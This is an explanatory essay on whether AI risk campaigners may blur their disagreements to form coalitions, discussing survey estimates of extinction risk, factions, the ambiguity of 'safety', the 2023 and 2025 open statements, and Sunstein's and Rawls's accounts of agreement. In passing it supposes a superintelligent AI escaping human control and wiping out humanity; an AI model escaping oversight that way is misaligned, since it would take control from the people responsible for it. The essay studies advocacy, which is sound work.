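# Whether AI risk advocates may blur their disagreements to build a coalition

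## What does it mean to blur disagreement in AI risk advocacy?

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that artificial intelligence is dangerous enough to call for slower development or stricter rules. Its advocates include machine-learning researchers, former employees of AI companies, trade unionists, clergy, bereaved parents and politicians of both left and right. They disagree about how large the danger is, what sort of danger it is and what governments should do about it, but they often campaign together. To do so, they settle on a shared claim, a narrow statement or demand that every member can accept, and leave aside the stronger claims that only some believe. This can be ordinary politics or deception, depending on what exactly the allies do.

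### What the campaigners disagree about

Estimates of the danger differ enormously. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those answers with the ones an audience at Harvard gave before an event on the subject, where the mean was 50.5%. That audience chose to come and answered a slightly differently worded question, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between experts and laypeople. It does show that two groups can both take the risk seriously and still give very different estimates. Superforecasters (people with unusually accurate track records) also disagree with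 specialists in the field, by roughly a factor of ten according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

People such as Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are at the far end of the range of views. Soares told NPR (2025) that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Such a system is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

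Many campaigners have other concerns. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organized a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed the speakers. Jacob Coxon had quit the AI company Anthropic over safety fears. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, cited an agreement protecting students' data as the type of solution she wanted. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were also listed, and Bannon complained about lying "Oligarchs". The Institute's declaration is broad enough to cover all these concerns. It calls for people to keep control over their own lives, for power not to gather in a few hands, and for AI companies to answer for what they do.

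Some of these worries compete. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias and discrimination, have long argued that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the distraction argument and traces it to a deeper difference between the safety community, which sees a problem of control, and the ethics community, which sees a problem of justice. The political left has a similar dispute. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026), Leigh Phillips defended Sanders's warnings against the many on the left who dismiss them as "criti-hype", alarm that flatters the industry by exaggerating what its products can do.

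Advocates disagree just as widely about remedies. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political camps kept by Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, describes an AI safety faction that wants binding rules on the leading companies and a populist faction that sees the problem as who controls AI. Some members of the safety faction want to shut AI development down, while others work with Anthropic or fund less drastic measures. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complained that her own circle considered it worldly to worry about over-regulation, when she thought failing to stop dangerous AI in time was a much worse mistake.

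The company heads who backed a slowdown in September 2026 also meant different things by it, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed employee-level access for outside evaluators, government regulation, and coordination between countries. Elon Musk suggested that competitors review one another's models for a week or two. OpenAI asked for common testing and incident-reporting rules, and its chief, Sam Altman, said that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid. This is closer to making the race safer than to halting it. Some campaigners would exclude these companies from the coalition altogether. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) argued that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be an ally once real checks on their power were proposed.

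These disagreements are connected. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that much of the dispute between the ethics and safety camps stems from the different probabilities they assign to humans losing control of AI. That difference leads them to disagree about urgency, funding, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and reached a compatible result. On extinction and jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both consider human extinction unacceptable. If the same holds among allies, a joint statement of their shared values will be easy to write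 but will leave out the forecasts and causal beliefs that divide them.

### Five practices

The complaint that advocates hide what they really think can refer to at least five practices, and they deserve separate treatment.

Signing a minimal shared claim is the most straightforward way to blur disagreement. The signers all believe the claim and mean the same thing by it, but each has further opinions that it does not mention. A demand that companies report serious accidents to a regulator would be a clear example. The 2023 and 2025 open letters are the most famous examples.

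Allies may instead unite around a word that they understand differently, and then it is doubtful that they share a claim. Gage gives the example of "accountability" in the September edition of *The AI Factions*. The safety faction takes it to mean evaluating models, while the populists take it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Two people could campaign together for accountability and each consider the other's programme irrelevant.

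An advocate can also ask for a second-best policy. Someone who wants development halted may lobby for mandatory testing because a halt has no chance of passing. She sincerely prefers testing to nothing, but a legislator who grants it may be surprised when she asks for more the next year. Gage attributes a related strategy to the AI populists, who treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses as real grievances and as gateways to larger demands about wealth and power. Many of them back a moratorium on data centers partly because it would widen the Overton window, the range of positions people can state in public without being dismissed.

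Speakers can blur disagreement by not volunteering a stronger claim, but some silence is normal in conversation. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left about four in ten of their value judgements and definitions unspoken, but they voiced 95% of their forecasts. So a campaigner who privately expects extinction and never mentions it is leaving out the kind of belief that people with a few hours to talk normally state. A witness with five minutes before a committee has more reason to leave it out. These figures are not evidence of anyone's motive.

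The last practice is telling different audiences different things. In the 2026 midterms the Public First network, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, supported Democrats through a group called Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through one called Defending Our Values. That alone is not inconsistent, since a campaigner can talk about work to one crowd and family to another and believe everything she says. But she contradicts herself if she tells one crowd that she wants a ban and the other that she wants only testing.

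Any of the five can be innocent. So can vagueness, which is often the honest way to express uncertainty. Vagueness is tactical when advocates choose words less definite than their own view because those words win more support. When withholding a view becomes misleading people about it is a further and harder question.

### Conflationary alliances and the word "safety"

The researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for a coalition that depends on an ambiguous word. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), Critch recalls asking some thirty people, mostly academics, between 2008 and 2018 what they meant by "consciousness". He got seventeen kinds of answer, from introspection to the sense of where one's limbs are, and more than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised. Nearly all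 of them still thought consciousness was valuable. Critch concluded that the word lets people agree that consciousness is important while each values a different thing. The confusion helps such an alliance grow, because its size depends on how many concepts the word conflates.

Such an alliance must therefore resist clarification somehow if it is to last. If its members worked out what each of them meant, they would split into factions, each attached to its own more precise term. Critch says this resistance may be deliberate, through the design of slogans and Overton windows, or may be just a habit that survives because vague coalitions last longer than clear ones. In *Conflationary Alliances*, an introduction to his posts on the subject, he describes a continual tension between learning to specify the separate concepts and maintaining the sense that everyone is on the same team.

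His evidence supports only part of this. His informal interviews, which he reported from memory, suggest that people mean different things by a word without realizing it, but they do not show that any alliance grew larger as a result or that anyone resisted clarification to protect one. A commenter on the post, Raemon, liked the concept but thought the half of the essay about the alliance would not have convinced a reader who did not already find it plausible.

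"Safety", which Critch listed as a likely case without arguing for it, has a better-documented history. Gage counts four meanings in current politics. To the safety faction it means extinction risk; to the ethics faction, bias and discrimination; to Trump's populist base, child safety; and to the technology right, regulatory capture in disguise. David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, gives an insider's view of how the word got so broad. By his account, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems like self-driving car crashes. This partly worked, but it diluted the term so much that colleagues could call themselves safety researchers without any interest in extinction, and the original group began to say "existential safety" to recover the meaning. Later the Trump administration and technology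 interests linked "safety" to "wokeness" and used the link to dismiss all these concerns, and some people switched to "AI security". That term is ambiguous too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that it can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting a nation from AI.

Krueger's story closely fits Critch's pattern, in which the founders gain allies by using a broad word, then find that they need to restore the narrow meaning. But this is one participant's interpretation, and Krueger himself thinks the confusion has not done the debate much harm.

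The ambiguity can also be unintentional. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides how they apply a word. Many safety researchers would agree that their field covers any harm from AI, but in practice they often treat it as the study of future catastrophes and regard bias or privacy as marginal. Such a researcher could sincerely assure an ethicist that "safety" includes her work and still give her the wrong idea.

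Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, views vague terms more favorably. He calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets communities cooperate without agreeing on a definition. But his own comparison shows that the term leaves open which harms count. The White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights dealt with discrimination and unintended harm, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt with mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could therefore meet either standard while failing the other.

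Critch does not think such alliances are always dishonest. He tries to join them only when he is willing to say openly that many members may mean different things by the word. If an alliance holds together after someone says this, it no longer depends on its members being unaware of their differences.

### Three allies and one sentence

Suppose three campaigners, Ana, Ben and Cleo, appear together before a legislative committee, and all endorse the sentence "AI must be made safe". Ana believes nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence and wants a permanent ban on building one. Ben wants companies to pause training of more powerful systems until they can show they can control them. Cleo expects ordinary engineering to make AI safe, provided an independent laboratory tests every model before release.

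Suppose the committee considers three bills. The first is a testing law, which is all Cleo wants, but Ana and Ben think it leaves the main danger untouched. The second is a conditional pause. Ben supports it, but Ana expects someone to declare the condition met when it isn't, and Cleo sees no need to stop. The third is a permanent ban, which satisfies Ana, but Ben and Cleo think it gives up the benefits of a technology that people could have learned to control. All three witnesses endorsed the same sentence, but there is no bill that all three would say fulfils it.

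A committee member learns very little from the sentence "AI must be made safe." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both opposed the slowdown in September 2026. By Huamani's account, both also spoke in favor of safety, with Zuckerberg saying that each company should ensure it independently and Huang that no new laws were needed. Either man could endorse the sentence without changing his mind. The member can tell only from the setting that these three want legislation.

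She will probably fill in the rest from her own opinions. If she already favors testing, she will count all three as supporters, when only one is and the other two might accept testing as a first step. She does not hear Ana's forecast, which is Ana's most important belief and, if correct, would make the testing bill nearly worthless, or that Cleo has considered the same forecast and rejects it. Knowing that they disagree would also help her see how unsettled the question is among people who have studied it. And if the three have never discussed their views with one another, they may be as mistaken about each other as she is.

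Small changes would turn this case into one of the other practices. If they ask only that companies report serious accidents, and mean the same thing by it, they share a minimal claim that nobody misunderstands. If Ana argues for the testing bill on the grounds that a ban cannot pass, she is asking for second best. She might also not mention the ban at the hearing, or tell a rally that same evening that testing is a sham.

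All of these cases raise two questions. The first is whether the campaigners wrong anybody, such as the committee member who votes on a false count of supporters, the public she represents, or an ally who thought the others wanted what she wanted. The second is whether blurring their disagreements helps bring about rules that reduce the danger and that last once the allies have to say which rules they meant. The answers can differ, since Ana, Ben and Cleo could treat everyone fairly and get nothing, or they could get their law from a committee that would have voted differently had it known what each of them believed.

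## What did the joint statements of 2023 and 2025 leave unsaid?

The three best-known joint statements on AI risk were very different kinds of text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter demanding a pause in the training of the largest AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published one sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short demand that nobody build superintelligence yet. The organizers had to choose between saying more and gathering more signatures, and readers tended to fill in for themselves whatever the organizers left out.

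### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be publicly verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would agree on safety protocols. The letter also listed many policies for governments to develop, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm. Its reasons were also varied. Four consecutive questions covered propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and loss of control over civilization, so a reader who cared about only one of these would still find it in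 the letter.

The letter contains no test for whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4, and it does not name the key actors. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed the first gap. It suggested that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, and that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

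They also explained that the Institute's staff wrote the letter, with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw the text when the Institute asked them to sign it. By the end of March the signers included Elon Musk, more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors. *Why They're Worried*, by the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023), reported 50,000 signatures within two months of the launch, but the Institute's page showed only 31,810 in August 2026. Neither source explains the difference. The Institute tightened its checks after pranksters added false names before the launch, which may partly explain the gap.

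### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec wanted to know what the signers thought of the letter. For a course project, they wrote to the first hundred signers whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT, hoping that a message from an MIT address would get through. They sent 143 emails. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the students spoke with 21 of them. They asked each for half an hour to discuss the letter, how far they agreed with it and where AI should go next. Busy people could instead fill in one of two forms, rating from 1 to 5 claims such as that the letter reflected their own thoughts, that a moratorium was necessary and that a moratorium would happen.

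Almost none of these signers had much hope of getting a six-month pause, and quite a few thought it unrealistic or even the wrong step. Some did want one, including Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, who thought stepping back for a while would be "a particularly wise decision". But Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. The signers shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast. They signed to give cautious developers cover, to push regulators to act faster, or to make the public pay attention.

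Only a few of the signatories interviewed shared the letter's concern with existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good. Most mentioned lost jobs. Others talked about misinformation, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, badly paid content moderators in Kenya, or the power of a handful of companies. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction, and argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of causing it. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, signed the same letter, which demanded that OpenAI stop what it was doing, although he did not want it to stop.

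This is looser than the minimal shared claim, where every signer believes the text. Vardi rejected most of this letter but signed because he valued the spectacle of technology leaders publicly declaring that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The Institute wrote in its FAQ that it didn't mind if signers disagreed with parts of the letter. But a legislator who counted all 31,810 signatures as votes for a pause would have been wrong about some signers, and possibly about a great many.

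Journalists gave that legislator little help. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the press focused on the letter, the Institute and a few famous signers, especially Musk and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Institute. They say it treated the hundreds of researchers whose names had made the letter credible as generic supporters. This is the students' impression of the coverage, and they did not count articles.

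Their sample cannot show how common Vardi's attitude was, because it is tiny and leans towards MIT, and three-quarters of the people they wrote to contributed nothing. Signers with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves than signers who simply agreed. The paper was not peer reviewed, and it summarizes its main results in phrases such as "almost none" and "more than a few". Still, a handful of interviews is enough to establish that accomplished people will sign a demand they don't support, which the list of names could not have shown.

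### One sentence about extinction

Signers of the next statement had to accept much less. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It includes no policy, deadline or probability.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement by its launch on 30 May 2023, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center lists signers by name without giving a total. The signers include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, Bill Gates, and the heads of the three leading AI companies of the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement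 Press Release* (2023) says that its staff confirmed every signature by email or personal contact, and that Meta's leaders had not signed.

The 2023 statement is so short that it leaves a lot open. "Extinction from AI" could mean a system that escapes human control or a person who uses AI to make a plague. "Alongside" could mean that the risk is as great as that of nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) complained that the first phrase suggested a rogue machine, when they thought a reckless or malicious person with AI's help was likely to do similar damage much sooner.

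Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut down their data centers at once. They supposed that most signers thought such systems were still some way off, in which case the harms AI was already causing were more urgent. But a signer could expect the danger in ten years and think the world needed ten years to prepare, which would make it a priority now without any need to switch off existing systems. The sentence doesn't show which signers held which of these views.

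The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, although he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he had read it as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, deserving as much effort as future pandemics but not panic. The New York Times and the BBC then ran headlines about experts warning of extinction. Schneier blamed himself for reading past the word "extinction" and decided he should learn not to sign group statements.

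The mistake was largely Schneier's, since the word "extinction" is in the first half of a very short sentence. But the Center for AI Safety made his position harder by titling its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which settles the ambiguity of "alongside" in favor of the more alarming reading. By November 2026 it had also changed the title of the page with the text he signed to *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

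Other readers found the sentence too weak. A policymaker complained to a later campaigner that it didn't make clear whether the experts wanted international cooperation, and the campaigner admitted that it could be mistaken for a request for research money. Team Human's 2026 petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, fills this gap by calling for a global slowdown through international agreements, though it leaves open how much to slow down and for how long. Popular video creators promote the petition, and the Center promised to deliver it to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

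### A prohibition that splits the signers

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. The statement does not specify where ordinary AI research ends and developing superintelligence begins, who would enforce the prohibition, how many scientists must agree, or how to measure public buy-in.

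The names near the top of the list, as reproduced in the commentator Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Counts of the signers differ. Zvi counted 32,214 soon after the launch. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but a month later the Institute's list of open letters had 134,015, a gap that a month's growth seems unlikely to explain.

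Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and all declined. He thinks their refusal shows that people who worry about AI safety have split into two camps. One camp wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members believe somebody will build it anyway, because of market competition or China, so their own company or country had better get there first. The other camp thinks nobody should race. Both camps signed the 2023 sentence, so Altman and Amodei appeared next to people who would like to stop their main projects. On government policy, Tegmark thinks the first camp leans toward voluntary commitments and the second toward binding standards like those for medicines. Most decision-makers he meets have never heard of this division and ask him whether he is for or against AI.

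Ana, Ben and Cleo, the three witnesses at the imaginary hearing, could all have signed the 2023 sentence. Cleo, who wants only independent testing, would probably refuse to sign the 2025 statement. Ana and Ben could both sign it, Ana because she expects that the scientific consensus will never come and Ben because he expects that it will. The 2025 statement therefore separates Cleo from the other two but does not show the difference between a permanent ban and a temporary one.

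Many of the people who replied to Tegmark disliked being asked, in effect, which side they were on. One worried that naming the camps would make them more real, because people would start defending a team instead of examining their beliefs. Another, who fitted neither camp, wanted governments to try hard for global coordination and researchers to prepare for its failure, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop alone. A third, who had signed in 2023, would happily have accepted the condition about scientific consensus but objected to "strong public buy-in", fearing that it would let opinion polls settle critical questions.

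A missing signature is weak evidence that somebody belongs to the first camp. Someone who refuses to sign because of the public buy-in clause may be as opposed to racing as Tegmark is. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he agreed with the statement but feared that signing would hurt his career. One signatory suspected that the Institute's announcement email would put off undecided technology workers by urging people to take their future back from "Big Tech".

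Tegmark also had defenders. One welcomed the statement for breaking up what Critch would call a conflationary alliance. This defender argued that one group of "safety" people wants to prevent what the other is trying to build, so a listener who can't tell them apart will misjudge both. That seems right up to a point, since a legislator does need to know whether the expert in front of her thinks anyone should build superintelligence under present conditions. But she can ask that directly, without sorting experts into sides.

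### Whether definitions can wait

Critics also complained that the 2025 text was too vague to turn into law. Tegmark answered that it was never meant to be as precise as a statute. In his view, campaigners first create the political will for a ban, and experts and legislators then work out the wording. He argued that laws against child pornography developed this way, because the public agreed on a ban before anyone had settled how to define "child" or "pornography". Zvi recounts an exchange in which Tegmark made the same argument about child labor.

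The policy analyst Dean Ball was not persuaded. He thought people would not enjoy signing any concrete version of the prohibition, because it would need a global organization with essentially unchecked power. He pointed out that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice. Someone at OpenAI who opposed the statement, but otherwise favors thoughtful regulation, objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, let alone of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. They also argued that a prohibition could drive development into secrecy, where it would be more dangerous.

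Supporters of the statement replied that Ball had chosen the worst possible implementation and then blamed the signers for it. One of them noted that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating a world authority. The blogger Scott Alexander defended declaring a value first and looking for a plan later, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball answered that he objected to the condition that somebody first establish safety, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. He would not have responded to an outright "never." The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

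Tegmark's examples support him on the order of events, but they concern things that already existed, such as children working in mines, while superintelligence does not yet exist. The disputes over child labor were about marginal cases, such as fifteen-year-olds on family farms, and a law that got those wrong would still have taken children out of the mines. The hard part of a law against superintelligence would be deciding which of today's research projects might lead to it, and the signers have expressed no opinion on this. Researchers have since described an international agreement that would put the prohibition into practice and might delay superintelligence for decades. Some signers will think that is what they asked for, but others, who had pictured a few years of extra testing, may not.

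### Short texts and published caveats

The organizers of both the 2023 and 2025 statements said they wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows experts are worried and knows that everyone else knows it too. The most thorough defence of short statements on these grounds comes from the organizers of another statement. They privately asked AI safety researchers, mostly outside the leading companies, to support a ban on superintelligence. Some agreed with the statement but would not sign, and the organizers wrote an FAQ answering their objections.

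They argue that most people don't know that many experts would favor a ban, would be astonished to hear it, and will give up on any text full of jargon and qualifications. If every researcher holds out for her own preferred wording, the result is many careful statements with very few names on each, and the public never learns that the researchers agree on the main point. Even a small revision takes a lot of work, because the organizers have to go back to everyone who signed the previous version. They also argue that if the experts who support a ban keep quiet, people will reasonably conclude that there aren't many of them.

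The organizers say that a researcher who finds the sentence crude can sign it and publish her caveats elsewhere, so long as it doesn't state anything she thinks false. They concede that a single and perhaps ambiguous sentence is a poor tool for thinking, and want it only to draw people towards better tools. They are less firm about accuracy than their condition for signing suggests, though. They accept that a signer might reasonably refuse a statement that fails to capture her views, but urge her to consider whether the disagreement really outweighs the benefit of adding her name. In a footnote they compare such a sentence to "the sky is blue", which isn't strictly true but is true enough when powerful people insist that the sky is green.

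Schneier did almost exactly what the organizers recommend. He signed, and two days after the launch he published his caveat on a widely read blog. The post corrected the record for anyone who looked him up, but it could do little for people who had seen only the headlines, the audience for whom the organizers had kept the sentence short. This is a weakness in the defence, because people who won't read a long statement won't read several hundred separate caveats to a short one either.

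Caveats don't help people who never signed. Zvi refused to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but was glad at first that it existed. He now thinks he was wrong about that. He writes that for years opponents have used the letter "as a club" against anyone who suggests that advanced AI might be dangerous, by claiming that such people must have wanted a pause in 2023 or want one now, which is usually false. If he is right, a statement with specific demands can cause a whole field to be associated with them, even though its organizers never consulted most of that field. He has no such complaint about the extinction sentence, which he signed and still admires, and which contains no demand that anyone could attribute to him.

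Organizers can do more about this than signers can. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the 2025 statement included comments from individual signers, among them Prince Harry, where journalists would see them alongside the text. One reader of the FAQ suggested starting earlier, by asking researchers what they would be willing to sign and drafting the sentence from their answers, as scientific bodies do with position statements. The pause letter's signers had no chance to shape its text this way. Organizers can also avoid headlines that are stronger than the statement itself. With precautions like these, the FAQ's defence is reasonably good, provided that people treat the statement as evidence that the signers are worried and look elsewhere for their reasons.

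### Whether the warnings served the companies

Lazar and colleagues also objected to who had signed the 2023 statement. They argued that technology has usually done the most harm through the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power. The company heads who signed were in the best position to do that, and the regulations they proposed against future rogue systems would cement their advantage. Lazar and colleagues compared these executives to a Prometheus who hopes both to profit from bringing people fire and to be trusted as the firefighter.

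The charge returned in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models were dangerous. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and that elections were close. Experts told her that the companies seemed to want public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the distraction argument, using AI's role in killing people in war as her example. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

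The best answer to the charge that these warnings are marketing comes from people who had little to gain. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a resignation post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, executives tone down their fears for the press. Hinton, Bengio and many other academics signed the 2023 statement without a company to promote. A warning can also be true when it benefits the person who gives it, just as a firm that sells smoke alarms may be right that houses catch fire.

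This deals well with the suspicion that the fear is fake, but that was never the main point for Lazar and colleagues. An executive can be sincerely afraid of superintelligence and still support rules that happen to suit a large company. The 2023 sentence contains no rule, so it could not entrench anyone by itself, but Altman and Amodei could also sign it without giving anything up. The 2025 statement would have required them to give up their central project, and they declined to sign. A critic will see self-interest in that pattern, but we would also expect it from people who honestly believe that somebody will build superintelligence anyway and that it had better be them. Neither the signature nor the refusal can show which explanation is right. To judge whether a company is using the danger to protect its position, a legislator would have to look at the particular rules it supports and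 ask which of its competitors could afford to follow them.

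## Is it fair to agree on a demand while disagreeing about the reasons?

Legislators regularly pass laws without agreeing on the reasons. One may vote for a prison reform to save money and another because she thinks the cells are cruel, and few people would call either of them dishonest. A critic of AI coalitions therefore needs a more specific objection than that the allies have different reasons. Some legal and political philosophers even defend this kind of agreement as a good way for people with deep disagreements to govern themselves.

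### How judges agree without a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called agreement on an outcome without agreement on the underlying reasons an "incompletely theorized agreement". In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he asked how law is possible among people who disagree sharply about basic values. He answered that judges agree on who wins a case and on a narrow explanation of why, and leave the deeper theory open. They start at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case and go higher only if they have to. Citizens can similarly support the same law for different reasons. Some want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, others because they worry about ecological stability, and others because an obscure species might one day provide a medicine.

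Sunstein's case is partly practical, since judges sit in groups, have many cases to decide and little time, and must keep working together. He quotes Stephen Breyer explaining why the commission that wrote America's federal sentencing guidelines relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme of its own. "We couldn't," Breyer said, because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He invited doubters to rank every crime by how much punishment it deserved and then compare their lists with their friends'.

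Sunstein also thinks this approach shows people respect. Someone's view of God or equality may be central to who she is, and a judge respects her by not attacking that view when the case can be decided without doing so. A court that settles only the cases in front of it can also take in new facts and moral views more easily than one committed to a complete theory of equality. By this standard, a trade unionist who supports audits of AI companies doesn't need to give an opinion on superintelligence, and an ally who expects extinction doesn't have to persuade her of that risk before they can work together.

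This defence is narrower than it may seem. One kind of incompletely theorized agreement Sunstein describes is agreement on a general principle whose application remains in dispute. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators have created large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving people who took no part in the agreement to decide what those words mean. But Sunstein's main interest is in agreement on particular outcomes. His 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* says that people who get stuck on an abstraction move to "a level of greater particularity". A coalition that settles on a vaguer phrase because it can't agree what to ask for is moving towards greater abstraction instead.

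Judges also have the power to decide a case once they agree, whereas campaigners present their agreement to a legislator as evidence about what she should do. She may care very much why they agree, and telling her would often help them. Ten witnesses who support audits for several independent reasons give her better grounds for voting yes than ten who all rely on one forecast, because the audits would still be worth having if the forecast turned out wrong. Allies with a good concrete proposal therefore have less reason to hide their differences than they may think.

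### A consensus or a truce

The philosopher John Rawls, as Sunstein notes, was more interested in people who disagree about particular cases but can agree on abstract principles. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls asked how a democracy could stay united from one generation to the next when its citizens will never share a religion or a philosophy. In his model case, people with three different views support the same principles of justice. Some do so because their religious faith teaches toleration, some because of a general moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and some because they find the political values sufficient in themselves. Each group has its own moral reasons, and none is merely putting up with the arrangement. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a guide for law students, gives the example of Catholics who draw on the natural law tradition and secular humanists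 who reach similar ideas about justice without it.

Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, or truce. For example, two hostile states sign a treaty because neither would currently gain by breaking it, but either will pursue its own aims at the other's expense if conditions change. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them was a truce that would end as soon as one side became dominant. To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, Rawls asks whether each party would keep supporting the terms if it grew strong enough to do without the others.

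AI coalitions can apply this test to themselves. Cleo, one of the three witnesses at the imaginary hearing, wants a testing law, and she would keep it if her side won complete control of policy. Ben would keep it too, because he needs tests to decide when his pause can end. Ana would ban superintelligence, but she could still want tests for the weaker systems that remained legal. Their agreement on testing is therefore sturdier than their disagreement about superintelligence suggests. By contrast, a company that trailed its rivals might support a limit on large training runs for different reasons, and stop supporting it once it took the lead.

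A truce needn't be unfair. Both states know what sort of treaty they have signed, and Rawls's complaint is that such arrangements are fragile because they depend on luck and the balance of power. That may be too pessimistic. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) challenges the premise behind it, that people who reason only from prudence cannot restrain themselves or take account of others. A coalition formed to pass one bill also needs to be much less durable than a constitution. It would be unfair, though, for one ally to treat the arrangement as a truce while letting the others believe it was a consensus, because they might then give up other opportunities for a partner who was planning to leave.

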